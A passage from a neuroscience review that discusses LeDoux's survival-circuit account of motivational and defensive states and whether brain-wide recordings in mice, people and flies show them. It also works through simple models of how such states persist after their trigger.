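
Danger often triggers an immediate response, but a hungry rat can't eat until it finds food. LeDoux argues that in such cases, the main effect of a survival circuit is to change processing throughout the brain in ways that help the animal reach what it needs. The search depends on incentives and learned actions. Once the animal reaches food or a mate, it performs innate acts such as eating or copulating.

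Much of the research on this search concerns the nucleus accumbens, a region near the base of the forebrain where dopamine helps energize behavior. The discovery that rats would work for saccharin, which satisfies no need, had led many researchers to treat motivation as a general process, separate from particular needs, that energizes behavior and directs it toward incentives. LeDoux accepted that motivation is partly general, but argued that part of it remains tied to the active survival circuit.

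His behavioral evidence comes from experiments on Pavlovian-instrumental transfer. In a typical experiment, a rat learns that a tone predicts food and, separately, that pressing a lever produces food. The experimenter then plays the tone while the lever is available. The rat has never learned to press in response to the tone, so any change in its pressing shows how the tone affects its motivation. In *Lesions of lateral or central amygdala abolish aversive Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer in rats*, Campese, Kim and colleagues (2014) value the method because it keeps the two kinds of learning separate.

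As section 1 described, food and water cues both make a hungry rat press more for food, but the food cue has a larger effect. A shock cue reduces pressing. These results suggest that motivation has a general part, which both the food and water cues engage, and a part specific to food. The general part would explain why a water cue increases pressing for food at all, and the specific part would explain why a food cue increases it more.

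Arousal must be a third part, because a cue for shock presumably arouses a rat strongly but still makes it press less for food. Arousal may make the rat more alert or vigorous, but something else must determine which actions benefit.

A cue for shock slows a hungry rat's pressing for food but speeds up a response that avoids shock. A single scale that speeds or slows every action can't explain both effects, although it could explain the earlier results more simply. On such a scale, the brain would rank all cues from good to bad. For a hungry rat, food would be very good, water somewhat good, and shock bad, and each cue would change pressing accordingly.

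Recordings in monkeys found that different neurons in the amygdala respond to attractive and aversive stimuli, and work in the nucleus accumbens found a similar separation. But most studies compared only these two broad classes, so two scales, one for attractive things and another for harmful ones, could still explain the results. LeDoux recognized that researchers had yet to determine whether the brain also processes cues for food and cues for sex separately. The evidence that defense differs from appetite is therefore stronger than the evidence that one appetite differs from another.

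By 2012 researchers had already drawn a finer distinction between two effects of cues, which Campese and Laurent (2023) describe in *Pavlovian-instrumental transfer*. In general transfer, a cue energizes actions of the same broad kind, so a cue for one attractive outcome can energize actions that earn another. In specific transfer, a cue for a particular outcome steers the animal toward the action that earns it and away from actions that earn others.

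These two forms of transfer depend on different parts of the brain. In *Double Dissociation of Basolateral and Central Amygdala Lesions*, Corbit and Balleine (2005) found that rats with damage to the central amygdala lost a different form of transfer than rats with damage to the basolateral amygdala, a neighboring group of nuclei that includes the lateral nucleus. A review, *Context, emotion, and the strategic pursuit of goals*, links general transfer to the central amygdala and the core of the nucleus accumbens, and specific transfer to the basolateral amygdala and the surrounding shell of the nucleus accumbens.

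This supports LeDoux's claim that motivation has separable parts, but the parts don't correspond neatly to his. Specific transfer can favor one food over another that serves the same need, so a preference for the lever that earns a particular food is not evidence of a state specific to hunger.

The effects of a cue also don't simply add up. *The three principles of action* discusses tests in which a cue signals a food that the rat could earn only from a lever that is missing. Through general transfer, the cue should still make the rat press the available lever more, but the rat presses at its usual rate. Some kind of inhibition seems to cancel the general effect, and the models the paper considers do not explain it.

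The separation is incomplete for defense too. Earlier work suggested that the routes for reacting and acting divide after the lateral amygdala, with freezing depending on the central amygdala and learned avoidance on the nearby basal amygdala. But Campese, Kim and colleagues found that a cue for shock no longer boosted a separately learned avoidance response in rats with damage to either the lateral or the central amygdala. Kim, Farb and colleagues (2022), in *General and Specific Aversive Modulation of Active Avoidance Require Central Amygdala*, likewise concluded that the central amygdala is needed for this boost as well as for freezing. Different outputs of the circuit can thus share some of the same neurons.

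### When danger competes with hunger

Feeding has its own circuits in the hypothalamus, which respond to glucose and to hormones such as insulin, leptin and ghrelin. Learned cues can influence these circuits through the amygdala. For example, a tone that a rat has learned to associate with food can make the rat eat even when it is full, through signals from the basolateral amygdala to the lateral hypothalamus.

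A tone that has been paired with shock does the opposite and suppresses eating, an effect that depends on the central amygdala. The central amygdala connects to the lateral hypothalamus, both directly and through other areas, but as of 2012 researchers had not established exactly where it acts to suppress eating. If it acts on the lateral hypothalamus, the two cues compete because one excites that region and the other inhibits it. Defense could then take priority without a separate part of the brain comparing the two needs and choosing between them.

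Campese, Gonzaga and colleagues (2015), in *Modulation of instrumental responding by a conditioned threat stimulus*, studied the defensive side of this competition by training rats to lick for sugar water and separately pairing a tone with shocks. The tone later suppressed licking, but less in rats with damage to the lateral or central amygdala.

Those results don't show whether the two regions work together or contribute separately. To test this, Campese and coauthors damaged the lateral amygdala on one side of the brain and the central amygdala on the other. These rats still had one working copy of each region, but no intact pathway between them on either side. For comparison, other rats had both regions damaged on the same side, which left the pathway on the other side intact. The tone suppressed licking less in the rats with damage on opposite sides, so the effect seems to require signals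 from one region to the other. The damage came after training, so it could not have prevented the rats from learning about the tone.

Defense also suppresses sex, by a different route. Parts of the medial amygdala that respond to threatening odors suppress reproduction through their connections to the hypothalamus. Danger may therefore take priority through several separate connections, each of which suppresses a different activity, rather than through one general mechanism.

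But danger does not always take priority. All activity, including fighting and fleeing, uses energy, so an animal's need for food grows until, in LeDoux's account, the risk of starvation outweighs the risk of harm. He doesn't explain how the brain compares these risks. In Engelke and colleagues' experiment, longer hunger reduced freezing but did not restore food seeking, so a single overall balance between hunger and danger is probably too simple an explanation.

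In LeDoux's account, eating, drinking or reaching safety ends the state. The end of a threat can be rewarding, since rats will learn a new action to turn off a cue that predicts shock. But an action repeated many times in the same setting may become a habit that no longer depends on reaching the goal, so a rat that keeps pressing a lever after a large meal may no longer be hungry.

### What LeDoux changed later

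In 2014 LeDoux argued that a threat produces local activity in the survival circuit, and that this activity causes the first, rapid responses, such as a rat's freezing. The global organismic state develops more slowly, out of freezing, hormones, arousal and the other responses together, so it can't cause the first freezing. The 2012 account could give the impression that the global state comes first and makes the animal freeze, release hormones and look for an escape.

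LeDoux now called the state "multidimensional, not unitary", because its components can be active to different degrees in different situations. He thought the state might still influence defensive behavior later in an encounter, but he was unsure whether the state as a whole does anything beyond what its components do. So he preferred the name "defensive organismic state" to "central motive state", which implies that the state itself organizes and controls behavior.

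More recent measurements support the distinction between fast and slow changes. In *Integrated cardio-behavioral responses to threat define defensive states*, Signoret-Genest, Schukraft and colleagues (2023) measured heart rate together with behavior. They identified rapid "microstates", each with its own behavior and heart rate pattern, and longer-lasting "macrostates" that affected the microstates. A macrostate could be a global state of the kind LeDoux describes, or just one slow component of it.

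In 2012 LeDoux suggested that researchers look for arousal specific to one survival circuit. By 2022 he argued that the active circuit partly tailors arousal to the situation. Some of what looked like general arousal may therefore belong to a particular need, which makes his division into parts less clear-cut. This also makes the state more specific, and so less like Hebb's general drive of 1955.

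He also put more emphasis on the difference between a survival function and the movements that carry it out. Every organism has to defend itself, but a bat flees by flying and a whale by swimming. An observer should therefore identify a defensive state by the need it serves, not by a particular movement such as freezing.

LeDoux's latest work has changed this account less. *What the functions of consciousness are depends on what one thinks* (LeDoux, 2025) is mainly about consciousness, and places the circuits for felt fear alongside those that control behavior and the body. In *Brain Explorer Rethinks Consciousness*, an interview with Horgan (2026), LeDoux said that his survival circuit proposal was new mostly in its terminology, because he had long separated conscious fear from the unconscious control of behavior.

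### How the two concepts compare

LeDoux considered the central motive state especially relevant to his own idea of a global organismic state. The two concepts overlap a great deal, but they are not the same. His earlier vocabulary was even closer to the central motive state. Scarantino points out in *Are LeDoux's survival circuits basic emotions under a different name?* that LeDoux had once defined unconscious emotions as motive states.

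| | Central motive state | Global organismic state |
|---|---|---|
| What starts it | For Morgan, signals from the senses or chemicals in the blood; for Bindra, bodily condition and incentives together | A trigger that activates a survival circuit |
| Where it is | In the brain | In the brain and the rest of the body |
| What makes it specific | It favors one class of stimuli and acts | It includes activity in a particular survival circuit, along with more general motivation and arousal |
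| How long it lasts | For Morgan, it persists without input from any one sense | The trigger sustains it, and slow hormones can prolong it |
| How it ends | For Morgan, through loss of its cause, a chemical, sensory stimulation or the acts it prompted | The animal completes the final act or reaches safety |
| Its role in behavior | It makes some acts more likely | It results from the first responses and may influence later ones |

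LeDoux's largest addition to Morgan's theory is a set of named circuits. Morgan had given experimenters little to damage or record from. LeDoux's theory predicts that disconnecting the lateral amygdala from the central amygdala should weaken some effects of a learned threat, and the 2015 experiment on licking tested this kind of prediction.

LeDoux also allows one trigger to have several separable outputs. Hebb had first proposed a separate sequence of brain activity for each hunger, and later one general drive for everything. LeDoux's account can include both, because a specific survival circuit can activate motivation and arousal that other circuits share. It also allows for partial states. For example, a rat may freeze while its hormones change very little, which would be harder to explain with a theory of one central state.

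Morgan's idea still has an advantage over LeDoux's on persistence, because Morgan claimed that the state keeps itself going, although he couldn't say how. LeDoux explains how a threat can have a stronger and wider effect, but the loop he describes depends on the threat, and slow hormones may only leave the animal more sensitive to the next threat.

LeDoux wrote in 2012 that the exact nature of global organismic states was "poorly understood", partly because of the limits of available methods. Brain imaging could cover the whole brain but could not distinguish individual cells or small circuits. Electrodes could record single cells, but usually in only one or a few areas at a time. To study a state that supposedly involves the whole animal, researchers would need to measure the activity of cells in many brain areas, along with changes in the body, while the animal responded to a threat or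 looked for food.

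## Do recordings across the whole brain show such states?

LeDoux suspected in 2012 that understanding whole-brain states might take "a new kind of neuroscience". He wrote that neuroscientists had become very good at studying individual brain systems but had done less well with functions that involve many systems. He wanted finer recordings of the brain and body, and a way to separate the effects of one survival circuit from those of general motivation and arousal.

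The Neuropixels probe has since provided part of what he wanted. It is a thin electrode with hundreds of recording sites along its length, so a single probe in a mouse's brain can record hundreds of individual neurons in several regions at once. Researchers can sample much of the brain by using several probes or by moving one to a new place each day.

### Thirst in the mouse brain

In *Thirst regulates motivated behavior through modulation of brainwide neural population dynamics* (2019), Allen, Chen and colleagues used these probes to record 23,881 neurons in 34 brain regions of 21 mice. The mice were short of water and learned that licking a spout would produce water after one odor but not after another. They completed about 226 trials on average before they had drunk enough and stopped responding. The experimenters then presented the same odors several dozen more times, so they could compare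 the same neurons when each mouse was thirsty and when it was sated.

When a thirsty mouse smelled the water odor, activity changed in its olfactory regions within about 150 milliseconds and in every recorded region within about 300. The first lick came after 0.86 seconds on average, so licking could not have caused these early changes. In a sated mouse, the same odor produced only a weaker, brief response. The olfactory regions still responded differently to the two odors, but this difference nearly disappeared in much of the rest of the brain.

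Activity before the odor arrived is better evidence of a lasting state than a changed response to the odor. About 35 percent of the neurons had a different baseline firing rate when the mouse was thirsty than when it was sated. Many changed their rate over a few trials and then kept the new rate for many minutes. As the mice became sated, 3,811 neurons fired faster and 4,584 fired more slowly, so thirst did not simply raise activity everywhere.

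To summarize thousands of neurons, Allen and colleagues calculated what they called a State mode, a weighted sum of firing rates that best separates thirsty from sated mice. A simplified version is

s = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

where each r is one neuron's firing rate and each w is its average rate in thirsty mice minus its average rate in sated mice. Suppose one neuron fires 10 times a second in thirst and 6 times in satiety, and another fires 3 and 5 times. Their weights are 4 and −2. The score is then 34 in thirst and 14 in satiety, and rates of 8 and 4 would give a score of 24, exactly halfway.

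The researchers built the State mode to differ between thirsty and sated mice, so its other properties are more informative. It stayed high throughout each trial, whichever odor the mouse smelled. It was also graded, falling about halfway toward its sated level near the end of the thirsty period, when the mice were licking less and starting later. The brain's responses to the water odor stayed about as strong as before until the mice stopped licking.

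Allen and colleagues built their brainwide picture by combining 87 sessions, each of which used a single probe to record about 255 neurons at a time. They therefore could not see whether all 34 regions changed together in one mouse at one moment.

### Turning thirst back on

Besides no longer being thirsty, a sated mouse has spent longer in the apparatus, may be tired, and has a stomach full of water. Any of these could change the activity of neurons across the brain, so the recordings alone could not show that thirst caused the difference.

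Allen and colleagues therefore used optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons respond to light. In seven mice, they targeted neurons in the subfornical organ, a small structure that detects when the body needs water. Once each mouse was sated, they used light to activate these neurons during another block of trials. The mice began licking for water again and responded to 94 percent of the water odors, compared with 97 percent when naturally thirsty. When the light stopped, the mice ignored the odors again.

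The brain's activity changed in the same way. Stimulation sped up the firing of 67 percent of the neurons that had slowed down as the mice became sated, and slowed the firing of 71 percent of those that had sped up. The State mode returned to about its level just before the mice became sated, and the wave of activity after the water odor also returned.

This is a causal test because the experimenters changed the activity of the thirst neurons without undoing the other differences. The mouse's stomach was still full of water, and even more time had passed. If the State mode had tracked only time, tiredness or the amount of water drunk, it should not have moved back toward thirst.

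The experiment shows that activity in thirst neurons can cause both the brain-wide pattern and the licking, but not that the pattern causes the licking, since the neurons might produce the two through separate pathways. Allen and colleagues acknowledge that the function of the widespread activity is still unknown, and that the task probably requires only some of the active regions.

Stimulation also did not restore the thirsty pattern of activity everywhere. Activity in the orbitofrontal cortex and part of the insula, two regions toward the front of the brain, again looked like that of a thirsty mouse. Activity in the medial prefrontal and retrosplenial cortex still looked like that of a sated mouse, perhaps because these regions retained information about recent drinking. Each region contributed only one to three recordings to this comparison, so it is uncertain exactly which regions changed.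 But if these results are right, a need can control behavior without changing activity in every region.

### Thirst or general motivation?

Allen and colleagues left open whether their State mode was specific to thirst. A hungry mouse might show the same pattern while working for food. If so, the pattern would be closer to the general drive Hebb described in 1955 than to a central motive state.

In *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023) made mice both hungry and thirsty and put two spouts within equal reach, one for liquid food and one for water. An odor signaled that a reward was available, and the mouse's first lick determined which one it got. The setup resembles the puzzle of Buridan's ass, which stands between food and water and cannot choose.

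The mice chose easily, but they tended to choose the same reward many times in a row and then suddenly switch, rather than always satisfying whichever need was greater. Even when hunger and thirst were about equal, they repeated their last choice more than 90 percent of the time. The lengths of these runs fit a constant chance of about 6 percent that a mouse would switch at each choice, which gives an average run of about 16 choices.

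In seven mice, Richman and colleagues used four probes to record many hundreds of neurons across the brain simultaneously. About 20 percent of the neurons had baseline firing rates that carried information about whether the mouse would next choose food or water. This activity predicted the choice before the mouse could know when the next odor would come or what it would be. The prediction was about as good after trials without a reward, so the activity was not just an aftereffect of eating or drinking on the previous trial.

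This is much better evidence of specificity than thirst alone. A mouse about to choose food and a mouse about to choose water are both awake, motivated and ready to lick, so a general rise in arousal would not distinguish them. But food was on the right and water on the left, so some of the neurons might have reflected a plan to lick to one side. When the researchers stimulated thirst neurons with no spout or odor present, activity still moved toward the pattern that preceded water choices. This makes a purely directional explanation less likely, although the test involved only two mice.

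Richman and colleagues explained the runs and switches with a model in which brain activity moves over a landscape with one dip for hunger and another for thirst. In simplified form, its rule is

dx/dt = −∇U(x) + noise

where x is the current position and U is the height of the landscape. The first term moves the activity downhill, which tends to keep it in whichever dip it already occupies. The noise occasionally pushes it out. As the mouse drinks, the thirst dip becomes shallower, so the activity leaves it more easily.

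The model correctly predicted that mice would be more likely to switch after a longer gap between choices, because the noise has more time to act. It also predicted that a brief burst of artificial thirst would only sometimes make a hungry mouse switch to water, and that the new choice could outlast the stimulation. The mice did keep choosing water for at least ten seconds after the stimulation ended.

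### A puff of air to the eye

Thirst develops slowly, but a threat can change an animal's state within a second. Kauvar, Richman and Liu (2025), in *Conserved brain-wide emergence of emotional response from sensory experience*, studied this faster change by directing puffs of air at the eyes of mice and people. Both blinked immediately, then kept the eye partly closed for some time afterward. People called the puffs unpleasant. In mice, the eye closed further with each of eight puffs, then took tens of seconds to reopen fully. The puffs affected more than the eyelid, since in a separate test they made mice seek rewards less.

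The researchers recorded thousands of single neurons in ten mice. They also recorded from seven people with epilepsy who already had electrodes implanted deep in their brains for medical reasons. These electrodes measure the combined activity of many neurons around each contact, so the human results are less detailed.

In both species, a signal about the puff spread across the brain very quickly, followed by slower activity. In mice, neurons in most regions responded quickly, but the response lasted longer in the frontal cortex and some other regions than in much of the midbrain. The slow activity built up over a series of puffs and then took tens of seconds to fade.

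Under ketamine, a drug that can make people feel detached from their experiences, people and mice still blinked and the fast signal still spread, but the slow activity and the longer eye closure decreased. People still noticed the puffs but minded them less, and one described them as "entertaining".

Kauvar and colleagues found that they could reproduce the drug's effect in a simple model by changing only one number, the time constant τ that sets how quickly activity fades after a puff:

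x(t) = x₀e^(−t/τ)

Here x₀ is the activity when the puff ends, and t is the time since then. Suppose the puffs come three seconds apart. If τ is 10 seconds, about 74 percent of the activity from one puff is left when the next arrives, so the activity can build up. If τ is 1 second, only about 5 percent is left, so the activity barely builds up.

This makes it plausible that the longer response depends on sustained activity, but ketamine has broader effects. It also shortened the brain's response to a neutral tone and sped up the natural fluctuations of brain activity when there was no stimulus. The drug therefore seems to weaken a general ability to sustain activity, which a defensive state may use.

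The human results also call for some caution. The researchers considered 14 people for the main analysis and kept the seven in whom ketamine clearly reduced the longer eye closure and the closure later recovered. This is a reasonable way to find brain activity that changes with the behavior, but the results can't show how often ketamine has this effect. The recordings also had only sparse coverage of the amygdala, which is central to LeDoux's account of defense.

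### Measuring the body at the same time

Signoret-Genest and colleagues supplied the bodily measurements that LeDoux had asked for, though they did not record across the brain. In their main experiment, 33 mice heard a tone and then white noise, followed by a mild shock. During the tone, the mice stood still and their hearts slowed. During the noise, they alternated between fleeing and standing still, and their hearts sped up.

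These brief combinations of behavior and heart rate are the microstates of section 3. Two slower changes, the macrostates, affected them over a session. The "ceiling", the highest heart rate a mouse could reach at a given time, gradually rose. "Rigidity", which limits how far the heart rate can move, fell, so the heart slowed more each time the mouse stood still.

Heart rate depended on more than movement. It rose whenever a mouse stopped being immobile, whether or not the mouse then walked, but not when an already active mouse began to walk. Heart rate during walking also varied with the threat. Relative to the ceiling, it was highest in settings associated with shock, lower in an open arena, and lowest in the home cage.

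The researchers then looked for neurons that could produce both parts of a microstate. Activating *Chx10* neurons in the periaqueductal gray with light made mice stand still and slowed their hearts, much as in a natural episode. Activating nearby excitatory neurons outside this group made the mice more active but did not change their heart rate. Inhibiting the *Chx10* neurons interrupted freezing in mice that had returned to a chamber where they had been shocked.

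A small group of neurons can thus coordinate the heart with behavior for a short time, but nobody has shown that these neurons also produce the slower macrostates. Not all survival circuits link the heart to behavior in this way. *The forebrain thirst circuit drives drinking through negative reinforcement* reports that thirst neurons influence the heart and behavior through separable pathways.

### Could movement or alertness explain the activity?

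A thirsty mouse may sniff, whisk and fidget more than a sated one. If these movements change activity throughout the brain, researchers could mistake that change for an internal state.

Movement has effects of this kind. Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues, in *Spontaneous behaviors drive multidimensional, brainwide activity* (2019), linked activity across the mouse brain to the animals' spontaneous behavior. According to *Facemap*, running, whisking and other facial movements explain much of this ongoing activity, and their effects continue while mice perform tasks. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of many research groups, found something similar on a much larger scale in *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (2025). It recorded 621,733 neurons in 279 brain areas of 139 mice making simple decisions, and found activity related to an upcoming movement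 almost everywhere. Responses to reward were also widespread.

Small animals show the same pattern, and researchers can image far more of their brains at once. *Global change in brain state during spontaneous and forced walk in Drosophila* describes earlier whole-brain recordings in nematode worms and larval zebrafish, in which movement affected activity even in areas that biologists had considered purely sensory. In *The spatial and temporal structure of neural activity across the fly brain*, researchers imaged every cell in a large part of the adult fly brain. The activity of most neurons rose or fell with running and flailing, over periods from seconds to a minute.

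The fly result affects how to interpret the persistence of brain activity as well as its breadth. If movement can affect neurons for up to a minute, activity that continues for half a minute after a stimulus might reflect how much the animal has recently moved.

Widespread activity alone is also weak evidence of such a state, because brain regions are so densely connected that many kinds of signal can travel far, whether or not they concern survival. Pessoa (2017) reviews these connections in *A Network Model of the Emotional Brain*. In one study of the macaque cortex, a core set of 17 regions had 92 percent of their possible connections.

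Allen and colleagues found evidence against part of the movement explanation. They measured the State mode before the odor, when the mice had no reason to lick yet. On the few trials when a thirsty mouse failed to earn water after the water odor, activity related to licking was weaker, but the State mode looked normal. When a thirsty mouse licked after the wrong odor, activity related to licking rose, and the State mode still looked normal. The State mode therefore doesn't depend on whether the mouse licks on a particular trial.

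But these comparisons concern only licking, and a thirsty mouse might also sniff or whisk more throughout the session. The stimulation experiment doesn't rule this out, because artificial thirst could bring back those movements along with the licking.

Richman and colleagues tested more directly whether the brain-wide pattern reflects only movement. Small movements predicted whether a mouse would choose food or water, but neural activity predicted the choice significantly better. This is the best evidence in these studies that the pattern contains more than movement, although the measurements may have missed some movements. The experiment is also the strongest evidence against general alertness as the explanation, because both choices require an alert mouse.

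In the eye-puff experiment, people's spontaneous blinks closed the eye about as far as the puffs did, but did not produce the same brain response. The sound of the puff without the air did not produce it either, so surprise alone does not explain the response. Spontaneous blinks are a better control for the fast phase of the response than for the slow phase, because a normal blink ends quickly. Some of the slow activity could come from holding the eye partly closed.

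Movement may be part of the state, so removing every trace of it from the data would be an imperfect solution. *Inferring internal states across mice and monkeys using facial features* uses facial expressions to identify such states in both species. If fear makes a mouse hold its whiskers differently, subtracting all activity related to whiskers may also subtract some activity related to fear. A better test compares animals that make the same movement in different states, as Signoret-Genest and colleagues did with walking. Researchers have yet to do this thoroughly with recordings across the whole brain.

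### How the findings score on the five marks

| Mark | Thirsty mice drinking | Mice choosing food or water | Eye puffs | Threat and heart rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific to one need | Uncertain; may be general arousal | Yes, hunger and thirst differ | Uncertain; no comparison with another need | Partly; heart rate follows the level of threat |
| Broad | Yes, 34 regions | Yes, from frontal cortex to midbrain | Yes, in both species, and mice seek rewards less | Heart and behavior, but no brain-wide recording |
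| Takes priority | Not tested | Yes, mice pursue one need at a time | Some evidence, from reduced reward seeking | Not tested |
| Persists after the trigger | Weak; artificial thirst ends with the light | Yes, for at least ten seconds | Yes, for tens of seconds | Slow changes last minutes, but the setting stays threatening |
| Ends when the need is met | Yes, as the mouse becomes sated | Partly; runs often end sooner | Uncertain; it fades with time | Not tested |

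The evidence is strongest for breadth, but breadth is also the easiest criterion to meet, since ordinary movement and decisions affect activity across the brain too. There is good evidence of specificity for hunger and thirst. None of these experiments compared an appetite with a threat while recording across the brain, although LeDoux's theory depends heavily on the difference between the two.

How well these states meet the persistence criterion depends on what counts as the trigger. In naturally thirsty mice, the state lasts from one odor to the next, but the body lacks water throughout, which continues to drive the state. When Allen and colleagues switched off artificial thirst, the neural responses immediately returned to their sated pattern. The ten seconds of continued water choices and the slow fading after eye puffs are better evidence of persistence, because the light or the air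 had already stopped. Both were much shorter than the hour or two that rats in burrows kept crying after meeting a cat.

Thirst shows most clearly how such a state ends, because the State mode falls as the mouse drinks. Mice choosing between food and water often switched to the other need before satisfying the first, which LeDoux's account does not predict. Their switching also shows that a need's priority can be temporary even when neither need has changed much. It tells us less about danger, because hunger and thirst were about equally urgent and neither had to suppress the other to keep the animal alive. Recording across the brain of a hungry rat as it smells a cat would directly test how danger takes priority over hunger.

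## What keeps the state going after the trigger has gone?

After Richman and colleagues switched off artificial thirst in their mice, the mice kept choosing water for at least ten seconds. Rats that had fled from a cat into their burrows kept crying for an hour or more. LeDoux's loop, as sketched in section 3, can't explain either case because it stops as soon as its trigger disappears.

Much of the evidence about what else might sustain a state comes from David Anderson's laboratory at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). It studies flies and mice, partly because researchers can switch chosen neurons on and off in both.

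### What to measure

*A Framework for Studying Emotions Across Phylogeny* (Anderson and Adolphs, 2014) lists four properties of emotional states that researchers can look for in any animal without asking what it feels. Persistence means a behavior outlasts the stimulus that set it off. Scalability means a stronger state changes how much the animal does, or what it does. An octopus, for example, camouflages itself when a threat is distant, but squirts ink and jets away when the threat gets close. Valence is the positive or negative quality of a state, which shows in whether the animal approaches or withdraws. Generalization means many stimuli can produce the state, and the state then affects how the animal responds to other things. For example, after experimenters shook honeybees hard, the bees responded more pessimistically to an ambiguous odor.

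Anderson and Adolphs call such states emotions, whether or not the animal is conscious of them. *Animal emotion* says this definition is very broad and prescribes how to use the word rather than describing how people already use it.

The four properties overlap with the five marks but are less demanding. A merely agitated animal could show all four, because none requires the state to serve one particular need, override other needs, or end once the need is met.

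Anderson and Adolphs also suggested why persistence and scalability might go together. A circuit that adds up signs of danger, a process neuroscientists call integration, has to keep a running total. If that total controls the animal's response, the response will grow as the signs accumulate and continue for a while after they stop.

### Ten seconds of light

A cat's odor can linger in a cage, which makes it hard to know exactly when the trigger has gone, but a light can be switched off instantly. In *Ventromedial hypothalamic neurons control a defensive emotion state*, Kunwar, Zelikowsky and colleagues (2015) used light to activate a group of neurons in the upper part of the ventromedial hypothalamus in mice, which they identified by the gene *SF1*.

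The mice froze within about half a second. About half of them froze for around eight seconds and then burst into fast running, often with vigorous jumping. These bursts required about five times as much light as freezing. Light too weak to cause much freezing still made mice leave the side of a box where they received it. Moderate light made them stop feeding, mating and fighting. The same neurons could therefore produce different kinds of defense at different levels of activity, and could give defense priority over other behavior.

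Some effects of the light outlasted its ten seconds. If the light turned off during a burst, the burst stopped almost at once, but the mouse spent about 40 percent of the next ten seconds frozen. If it turned off while the mouse was freezing, the mouse often began to run around the edge of the cage, and some mice tried to jump out. The jumping lasted 15 to 20 seconds and the faster running 40 to 60 seconds. Mice that had stopped mating also took longer to start again.

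Kunwar and colleagues gave other mice a fluorescent protein in place of the protein that makes neurons respond to light. These mice did not freeze or run, so neither the light itself nor its heat caused these behaviors. In the mating test, they also tested the same mice with yellow light, which does not activate the neurons, as a comparison.

The light may have raised a single level of defensive arousal, which then fell slowly. This fits the freezing that followed a burst, since freezing requires less activity than a burst. The jumping that followed freezing fits less well, because jumping otherwise appeared under the strongest stimulation. Some of the jumping may have been a rebound from the sudden end of the light.

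The experiment also doesn't show what kept the state going. Stimulation nearly doubled the level of corticosterone, a stress hormone, in the blood. The *SF1* neurons send signals to many other brain regions, including the periaqueductal gray, any of which might have stayed active after the *SF1* neurons stopped firing.

### Neurons that outlast the rat

Caltech's *How Fear Persists in the Mouse Brain* describes a 2020 study in which Ann Kennedy, Kunwar and colleagues exposed mice to a real predator, a rat. When a rat is nearby, a mouse hugs the walls instead of roaming. Neurons in the ventromedial hypothalamus became active when the rat appeared and stayed active for tens of seconds after the researchers removed it. When the researchers silenced these neurons, the mice behaved as if they were unafraid.

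The rat might have left an odor that kept triggering the neurons. The researchers therefore played only sounds at the frequency of rat calls, since sound doesn't linger as odor can. The mice still showed lasting defensive behavior, and the neurons again stayed active for tens of seconds.

This result makes it less likely that hormones alone keep the state going. Anderson concluded that lasting fear states involve persistent electrical activity in the brain, not only raised stress hormones. Raised hormone levels also can't by themselves explain why the mice in Kunwar and colleagues' study stopped freezing within about eight seconds, because stress hormones can stay high for many minutes.

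Recordings from individual neurons showed that the sound of a rat and the presence of a rat activated different groups of neurons. Kennedy built models in which neurons kept one another active through a loop, released a lingering chemical, or did both. Only the combined models reproduced both the long activity and the difference in activity between the two threats.

### Shadows over flies

Flies have no hypothalamus, but their defensive behavior can also outlast a threat. In *Behavioral responses to a repetitive visual threat stimulus express a persistent state* (2015), Gibson and colleagues repeatedly passed a shadow over flies in an enclosed arena. As the shadows continued, the flies ran faster and hopped more, and they occasionally froze. Flies that were eating left their food, even though they were starving, as Gibson told Vice.

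The flies did not return to the food as soon as the shadows stopped, and they took longer to return after more shadows. This is hard to explain as a reflex, since the last shadow was the same in each case. The flies' speed and hopping also stayed raised, so the delay was probably not just the extra time that flies that had scattered farther needed to find their way back.

Gibson and colleagues could model these responses with a leaky integrator, a running total that slowly drains away. Suppose that each shadow adds 1 to the total, which fades exponentially with a time constant T, like the activity after an eye puff in section 4. If the total is x₀ when the shadows stop, and a fly returns to its food once the total has fallen to some threshold θ, the fly stays away for a time

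t = T ln(x₀/θ)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that T is 50 seconds, θ is 0.5, and shadows come five seconds apart. Two shadows leave a total of about 1.9, and the fly returns after 67 seconds. Ten shadows leave a total of about 6.6, and it returns after 129 seconds. Five times as many shadows keep the fly away only about twice as long, because the total leaks between shadows and falls fastest when it is high.

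Later work on flies found similar effects with other disturbances. *Behavioural and neurogenetic evidence for emotion primitives in the fruit fly Drosophila* reports that flies' movements in an open arena changed more after longer periods of mechanical shock or social isolation. A threat can also change how a fly responds to something else. According to IRCN (2023), a neuroscience institute at the University of Tokyo, frightened flies run from a visual object that calm flies ignore. *Threat gates visual aversion via theta activity in Tachykinergic neurons* traces this change to neurons that release tachykinin, a neuropeptide. Neuropeptides are small protein-like signalling molecules whose effects are often much slower than those of ordinary synapses.

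### How a loop can hold activity

The leaky integrator describes how long a state lasts but doesn't explain why the leak is so slow. A neuron's own response to a brief input usually fades in a fraction of a second. One way to extend that activity to a minute is recurrent excitation, in which active neurons keep the group active by exciting one another.

Let x be the activity of such a group, I its input, τ the time constant with which activity would fade without the loop, and w the strength with which the group excites itself. Then

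τ dx/dt = −x + wx + I

The term −x pulls the activity down, and wx pushes it back up. Once the input stops, I is 0, and the equation becomes

dx/dt = −(1 − w)x/τ

so the activity fades exponentially with an effective time constant of

T = τ/(1 − w)

If τ is 0.1 seconds and w is 0.998, T is 0.1/0.002, or 50 seconds, which is 500 times as long as the activity would last without the loop.

Unlike LeDoux's loop, this one can run without a trigger, because the group's own activity serves as an input to the group.

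The weakness of this mechanism is that w has to be almost exactly right. A slower process in the loop makes the tuning much easier, as these values show:

| Time constant without the loop (τ) | Self-excitation (w) | Effective time constant (T) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 0.997 | 33 seconds |
| 0.1 seconds | 0.998 | 50 seconds |
| 0.1 seconds | 0.999 | 100 seconds |
| 20 seconds | 0.5 | 40 seconds |
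| 20 seconds | 0.6 | 50 seconds |
| 20 seconds | 0.7 | 67 seconds |

With fast synapses, raising w by 0.1% doubles the duration from 50 to 100 seconds, and if w exceeds 1, the activity grows without limit. With a slow signal such as a neuropeptide, w can vary by 20% in either direction and the activity still lasts about a minute. This may be one reason Kennedy's combined models worked best.

Hormones act even more slowly. They could keep the animal sensitive for many minutes, as section 3 described, or raise w, which would make activity in the brain's own loops last longer.

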